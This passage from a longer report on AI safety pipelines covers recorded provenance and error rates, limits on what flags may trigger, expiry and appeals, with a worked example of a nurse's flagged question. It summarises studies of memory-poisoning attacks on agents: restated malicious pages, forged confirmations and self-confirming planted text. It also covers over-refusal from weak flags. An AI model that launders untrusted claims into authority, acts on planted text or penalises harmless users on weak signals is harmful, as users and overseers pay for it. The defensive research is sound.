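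### Cases that never become public

These cases became public because something had gone wrong and somebody could prove it. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021, and Hill described two of the account holders, both of whom the police had cleared. There could be very few others like them, or there could be thousands. Most people in this position have no police report to show, and many would not want to tell a newspaper what Google had accused them of.

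Wrongful arrests are also hard to count. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that hundreds of Americans had been arrested after a face match, and that many never learned of the match because police rarely disclose it. People can't challenge a match they don't know about, and when an innocent person accepts a plea bargain, the case is recorded as a success. On the other hand, correct matches that led to careful investigations seldom make the news.

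With missed warnings, the bias is even stronger. The case of the flagged user in Tumbler Ridge who went on to kill people was widely reported, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users wrote similar messages and harmed no one. Companies also prefer to publicize successes. When OpenAI announced its 200 referrals, it linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals were disrupting violent plots. One of those reports was about the Brazilian farmer, whom nobody had charged. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates.

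Amazon is the exception among these cases because it had people review the flagged files and published how many had been flagged wrongly. Without that review, people would still read its 1.1 million reports as evidence of a sharp rise in abuse material.

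## Design patterns that preserve a signal's evidentiary standing

The Michigan State Police wrote in capital letters that their face match was not probable cause for an arrest, but Detroit police officers made the arrest anyway. Software can block an action that the evidence doesn't support instead of only warning against it, as long as it receives the evidence in a form it can check.

In 2026, several research groups tested such designs on AI agents. They stored the source of each claim as data, matched actions to the authority behind them, made agents open original records, and filtered out records that were no longer valid. Nearly all the tests involved clearances, such as a false note that a user had approved a payment. The case for attaching error rates to flags, limiting penalties on users, and building in appeals rests mainly on probability theory and past failures.

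### Verification status stored as data

Hu found that putting a caveat back into a note only partly repaired the damage. An alternative is to keep a claim's status outside the text, in a field that a summarizing model can't rewrite.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that turn past conversations into short memory notes. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user makes a claim, such as stating a home address. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source with no authority to settle it, such as an outside document. The agent later gets a task that depends on the claim, and it should act only if the user made it. The table gives averages for seven models that received a ready-made memory.

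| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the strictest label that fits any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its own correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
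| The claim with its own correct label and its source in words | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the models couldn't tell the two situations apart. The general warning and the strictest label made them act less often in both. Only a correct label for each claim made them properly selective.

The labels also worked when a model had to assign them. In a complete pipeline, a model identified the message behind each memory, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to zero, while authorized ones stayed about the same, at 139 and 140.

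However, a label works only if the agent heeds it. GPT-5.4 mini took 33 percent of the unauthorized actions even with the correct label attached, while the other six models took less than 2 percent. Written rules have a similar weakness. According to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), low-authority claims that supported an action kept much of their influence even when an explicit rule stated which sources have authority.

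Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, therefore leave the decision to ordinary code. Their system stores each memory with its source, its trust level and a history of how models have rewritten it, and the model that writes the memory can't change these fields. A summary never gets more authority than the material behind it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

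A claim's authority can rise only through a recorded event, such as the user confirming one particular payment. Before the agent acts, a *gate* (code that can stop the action) compares the claim's authority with the action's risk. Text from a web page is enough for looking something up, but a purchase or a password change requires the user's confirmation.

The stored sources and the gate were both necessary. In 42 cases with memories from Llama-3-8B, describing the sources in the text without a gate let every attack through. A gate without reliable source records stopped every attack, but also every legitimate action. The full system stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action.

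The labels are the weak point. In a larger test with a fifth of the source records missing, no attacks succeeded, but only 81 percent of legitimate actions went through. When attackers could forge 10 percent of the confirmations, about 9 percent of attacks succeeded.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) examines how attackers can hide where a claim came from. An agent may restate a malicious web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the page, or several planted pages may seem to confirm one another. In tests on eight models, these tricks worked 68 percent of the time against an undefended agent and 47 percent against a defense that traced how each memory had arisen. They never worked when a program fixed each memory's authority according to the channel it arrived through and treated everything derived from an untrusted memory as untrusted too.

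A channel label doesn't show whether a claim is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses this about a similar system, in which a sender may lower the trust level of its own material but never raise it. Designers also need different policies for different uses. Zhan and colleagues let a user's own statement authorize a change, which is sensible when the change is to a home address. If the nurse's chatbot applied that policy to its safety limits, anyone could relax them by claiming to be a nurse. Her statement could instead affect how technical the answers are without changing the limits.

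### Scores that come with their error rates

A stage that receives only a flag can't weigh it. It also needs the score, the threshold, the error rates at that threshold, and a description of the cases used to measure those rates. The description matters because an error rate measured on obvious attacks may be far lower than the rate on disguised ones.

The error rates should come from cases with known answers, because models are poor judges of their own reliability. *Brier scores* measure the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an untrained model's confidence scored above 0.34 on logic and math problems, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering "50 percent." The next agent relied on this confidence when it was available. When the researchers marked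 it as unavailable, the agent judged the content instead and stayed accurate, so marking confidence as unknown can be better than passing on an unreliable number.

A second model doesn't necessarily judge reliability any better. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often repeated analyses would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequencies, and 0.18 when the data contained no real effect.

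Good calibration isn't enough either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a hypothetical team that automatically blocks software changes when a reviewing agent is more than 85 percent confident of a bug. Because the agent's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, dozens of legitimate changes get stuck. Recalibration could make the agent's average confidence match its accuracy without helping the team choose which changes to block. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

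A pipeline's error rate also can't be calculated from the error rates of its stages alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated at every step but badly calibrated over a whole task. If each of ten steps is right 90 percent of the time, all ten are right in about 35 percent of tasks when errors are independent, and in 90 percent when errors always occur together.

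Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, propose a rule for passing error estimates along a chain. For a stage that receives one earlier message, it is

r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a × p)

Here p is the chance that the earlier message is wrong, a is the chance that the stage accepts a wrong message, u is the chance that the stage makes an error of its own, and r is the resulting chance of error. If p is 30 percent, u is 5 percent and a is 90 percent, then r is about 31 percent. If the stage is more critical and a is 10 percent, r falls to about 8 percent.

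In tests on math, medical and programming questions, the rule improved the ranking of wrong answers by about 6 percent on average over estimates that ignored earlier stages. But it assumes that inherited errors and new ones are independent. It also relies on each model's own rating of how far it accepted the earlier message, so the estimate would be too low if a model copied the message but rated itself as critical.

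### Limits on what a signal may trigger

A pipeline can also limit the actions each signal can trigger, even when the signal's confidence appears high. A weak signal could trigger a request for more evidence or a brief, reversible restriction, while a lasting penalty would require evidence beyond the signal itself.

Agent researchers apply similar limits to individual facts. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a system in which a source may help identify something but not set the most important values. For instance, an email might identify which supplier sent an invoice but not set the bank account for the payment. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent may quote or summarize untrusted material, but doing so doesn't authorize a different action. A safety pipeline could likewise let a toxicology flag determine which model answers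 the current question, but not change the status of the user's account.

Using a weak signal only to request more evidence has some experimental support. In *UA-ChatDev*, Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong (2026) built a team of software-writing agents that searches the web when an agent's answer seems uncertain. They set the threshold so that about 10 percent of correct answers would also trigger a search. This is tolerable because a needless search only takes time, whereas blocking answers at the same threshold would discard about one correct answer in ten. With one of the two models they used, the share of programs that ran without errors rose from 78 to 86 percent.

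Reversible steps can still add up to a penalty. Ten consecutive one-day restrictions amount to a ten-day ban, even if each is within the rules. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their gate, which doesn't fully cover a series of low-risk actions that together cause serious harm. A pipeline therefore needs a limit on the total effect of signals that share a cause. Temporary restrictions should also end automatically unless somebody renews them on new evidence.

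### Original evidence for the deciding stage

The stage that makes the decision should receive the original material, because what a summary leaves out cannot be recovered from it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) applies this to long conversations, which agents often shorten to save space. The component that authorizes an action must receive all of the user's messages in their original order, not the shortened version. It refuses to proceed if a message is missing, repeated or out of place.

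A link to the evidence may not be enough. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories and let them open the source records of two. One memory prohibited a tempting discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The agents rarely checked that memory, and in the main experiment they followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 trials. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show them the relevant record, they made the up-to-date decision in 145 of 150 trials, up from 34.

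That comparison shows how much a well-chosen check can achieve, but in a real pipeline, nobody knows in advance which record matters. In a later experiment, a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked as well as showing the agents the relevant record. The agents also opened the relevant record much more often when they could check four of the six memories, so some of the failures came from allowing too few checks.

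This is a reason to show human reviewers the whole conversation by default instead of a link to it. Showing the label only after the reviewer has formed an opinion may also reduce automation bias. Showing whole conversations takes more reading time and reduces privacy, because more employees see conversations that are mostly harmless. Companies that delete conversations before scores could stop using a score to restrict anyone once its conversation is gone.

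### Second opinions that add evidence

Two notes in an agent's memory may come from the same web page. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes tracing each claim to its original sources. Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one recognized source and they share none.

He and Yu tested their system on 24 hand-written cases. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsupported statements and let through the five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the 19. The cases check that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show how it would perform with a language model.

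Tracing sources is less useful for detectors. A probe and a classifier that read the same conversation fail a test for separate sources, although the classifier may add a lot of evidence. Two detectors that read different messages may pass even if they learned from the same mislabeled examples. Measuring how much a second detector adds requires labeled cases.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add a check. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes requiring several participants to approve an action from letting each of several participants approve it alone. An agent that creates helpers with the same permissions as its own lets each helper approve actions alone, which gives a bad request more chances to be approved.

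Requiring independent confirmation also makes a strict system more usable. In Louck's design, untrusted information can lead to an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. When Louck removed this route, attacks still failed, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96 to 77 percent. Requiring three or four sources would send more legitimate actions to the user for approval, and people who get many such requests may stop reading them.

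### Flags that expire

A record can be genuine but out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a system for agents that share work, keeps a claim's origin separate from its period of validity. Its example is a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after someone cancels the booking.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested what happens when an organization replaces a policy but its agents' memory keeps the old version, marked as revoked. In two of the five memory systems they examined, a search could return both versions, and the old one always came first. One of the two did this only after the researchers changed a setting. Agents using these two systems took the action the new policy prohibited in 43 percent of 1,620 trials.

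Telling the agents to ignore outdated policies reduced this only to 37 percent, because the agents couldn't see which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agents read them reduced it to zero. But the filter needs records to be reliably marked or dated. An early version of the researchers' guard inferred which record was newer from the order of the search results. In one system, this hid the current policy, and unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 percent.

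Safety flags should also expire, and some events, such as a new version of the detector, should trigger a review before then. For example, most of the biology flags from Fable 5's launch would probably not occur under the classifier that Anthropic retrained in August 2026. A pipeline that still counted those flags against users would be applying a standard that Anthropic had dropped.

A patient attacker can wait for a flag to expire, and evidence of a slow plan may take months to accumulate. An expired flag could therefore still be a reason to review the old and new conversations together, but not enough on its own to restrict the user. Clearances need to expire too, so that a researcher who leaves a laboratory doesn't keep the access that came with the job.

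### Notice, appeal and a log of overrides

A user who learns that a classifier has switched their conversation to another model can supply facts that no detector has, such as why they asked a question. The notice should identify the affected conversation, give the general reason, state the consequence and how long it will last, and explain how to object. Someone who loses their account, as Mark did at Google, needs a way to object without using it.

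An appeal can correct a mistake only if the reviewer considers new facts and the result reaches every stage that acted on the flag. Appeals also provide evidence about the detector's accuracy, but the appealed cases may not represent the rest. Suppose 500 users get a fallback, 40 appeal, and reviewers correctly reverse 30 of these cases. At least 6 percent of the fallbacks were then mistakes, but the 75 percent reversal rate can't be applied to the other 460 users, who may have given up or had no good objection. Reviewing a random sample of the cases without appeals would help estimate how many of those were mistakes.

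Later stages can also cancel a correct alarm without anyone noticing. Many systems have an *allowlist* of exempt users or phrases, or a rule that ignores low scores. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 harmful requests and an allowlist lets 20 of those through. The company may report that its detector catches 95 percent, but the pipeline stops only 75 percent. To measure the difference, the company needs each stage that softens or overrides a verdict to record the original verdict, the rule it applied, and whether a person or a program made the change.

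Two open-source projects still allow exemptions from their checks but now record them. Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications, has a built-in agent that can make some tool calls without asking for approval. Since version 4.18.0, each call shows whether a person approved it, the conversation authorized it or a policy waived approval. The security scanner retire.js has an option that turns off a safety check on the connection it uses to download its list of known flaws. Since version 5.6.0, its reports show when that check was off.

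A log doesn't stop anything by itself. When Louck removed the log from the agent defense, attack success and legitimate task completion didn't change. A log is useful only if someone reads it and can correct the decisions it reveals.

### One record through three stages

*Pramana* (2026) proposes structured records for claims that AI agents send one another. A record of a measurement, for example, includes the value, the method, the source and the uncertainty. A safety flag could have a similar record. Suppose a probe flags the nurse's question about ricin. The probe has the same error rates as the first detector in the earlier example, and 1 in 10,000 exchanges in its traffic is harmful. The numbers below are invented.

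| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Activation probe, version 7 |
| Claim | This exchange may be seeking harmful help with poisons |
| Does not apply to | The user's character, job or other conversations |
| Score | 0.71, with a threshold of 0.40 |
| Test population | A random sample of ordinary traffic, plus attacks by hired testers |
| Error rates | Flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones |
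| Chance of harm after the flag | About 0.19% |
| Checks done | None |
| Original evidence | The full conversation, stored for 30 days |
| Permitted action | Send the exchange to the classifier |
| Expiry | When the classifier finishes, or after one hour |

The company works out the permitted actions in advance. As before, it considers a missed harmful exchange as bad as 100 wrong refusals. It assumes that each action below would prevent the same harm, and uses the earlier formula to calculate how likely harm must be before it permits each one.

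| Action | Cost of a mistake, in wrong refusals | Required chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Refusal | 1 | 1% |
| Closed account | 100 | 50% |
| Police report | 1,000 | 91% |

A chance of 0.19 percent is too low for any action in the table, so the probe may only escalate the exchange, which takes a moment of computing time. Its high score of 0.71 doesn't change this unless the company has measured separate error rates for high scores.

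The classifier reads the question and the draft answer and returns "toxicology, 0.62", which is above its threshold. It flags 90 percent of the harmful exchanges that the probe sends it. It flags 1 percent of ordinary harmless traffic, but in a test on 1,000 of the probe's false alarms, it flagged 100, or 10 percent. Its likelihood ratio for exchanges sent by the probe is therefore 9, which raises the chance of harm to about 1.7 percent. If the company had assumed that the classifier's errors were independent of the probe's, it would have used a ratio of 90 and calculated 14.6 percent.

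At 1.7 percent, the router can use the weaker model or refuse, but it cannot restrict the nurse's account. It switches to the weaker model, because a mistake then does less damage, and tells her. The updated record shows that the classifier was given the question and the draft answer but not the rest of the conversation, and that the switch ends with the conversation.

The nurse objects to being switched to a weaker model. A reviewer reads the whole conversation before seeing either score and finds that she was asking about a patient's symptoms and treatment. This is new evidence, so the reviewer may restore the stronger model for this conversation and mark both flags as resolved. The flags no longer count toward any total for the nurse's account, but they stay in the log so the company can measure its false alarms.

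The reviewer hasn't checked whether she is a nurse, so the record must not list her as a "verified medical professional". The clearance applies only to this conversation.

If the reviewer had found a plan to poison a named person, that would also have been new evidence, and much stronger than either score. The reviewer could then have briefly suspended the account and sent the messages to a specialist team. The team could have reported the case to the police based on the messages, and the two flags would have added little to that evidence.

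### Delay, probing and dangerous misses

Checking stored fields is fast. Louck's gate took 1.3 microseconds per decision, while asking a language model whether a memory looked malicious took about two seconds. Collecting more evidence is slower. Ogunsusi and colleagues based their software-writing agents on ChatDev but had them search the web when uncertain, and the agents took about twice as long as ChatDev.

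More review isn't always worthwhile. In an example, *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong yes-or-no decision and a loss of 45 to sending the case to a person or a slower procedure. Sending it on reduces the expected loss only if the chance of a wrong decision is above 45 percent. The better of two answers is never more than 50 percent likely to be wrong, so review is worthwhile only when that chance is between 45 and 50 percent. The range is wider in safety work because the loss from a miss can be far larger than the loss from a review.

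Companies can also save effort by matching a signal's quality to its use. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a score for routing cases only has to rank them. A detector that only chooses conversations for inspection therefore needs less testing than one that can restrict users. Companies have to update the test results when the detector or its traffic changes, because a record with outdated error rates may mislead people more than a flag with no error rates would.

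Explaining decisions to users can help attackers. Someone who sees the exact score after every attempt can keep changing the wording until the score drops. A notice with a general reason and no score reveals less, though a patient attacker can still learn from it. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards, before users objected.

Some rules remain effective even when attackers know them. Louck's tests included attackers who knew how the defense worked and planted text that claimed to confirm itself. These attacks failed because the gate relied on the text's recorded origin, which the attackers couldn't change. Companies can therefore publish their rules about permitted actions, expiry and appeals more safely than their classifier thresholds.

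The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when the danger is so great that even a tiny chance of it justifies a block. For requests that could help someone start an epidemic, a company may reasonably consider a miss so harmful that the probe's flag alone justifies a refusal. These patterns allow that. In the record, the company would permit a refusal at the first stage and note that it expects nearly all such refusals to affect harmless users.

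If the company weights a miss heavily enough, the earlier formula would justify severe penalties, even a police report after every flag, because it assumes that each action prevents the same harm. A refusal already withholds the dangerous answer, so a police report has to be justified by the additional harm it would prevent, such as an attack the person could carry out without the chatbot. The probe's flag is very weak evidence of such a danger.

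An emergency may leave no time to collect better evidence before taking an irreversible step. A pipeline can let a trained person make an exception in such cases, record the reason and arrange an immediate review. In the Brazilian case, a fixed date for re-examining the evidence might have shortened the farmer's 54 days in custody.
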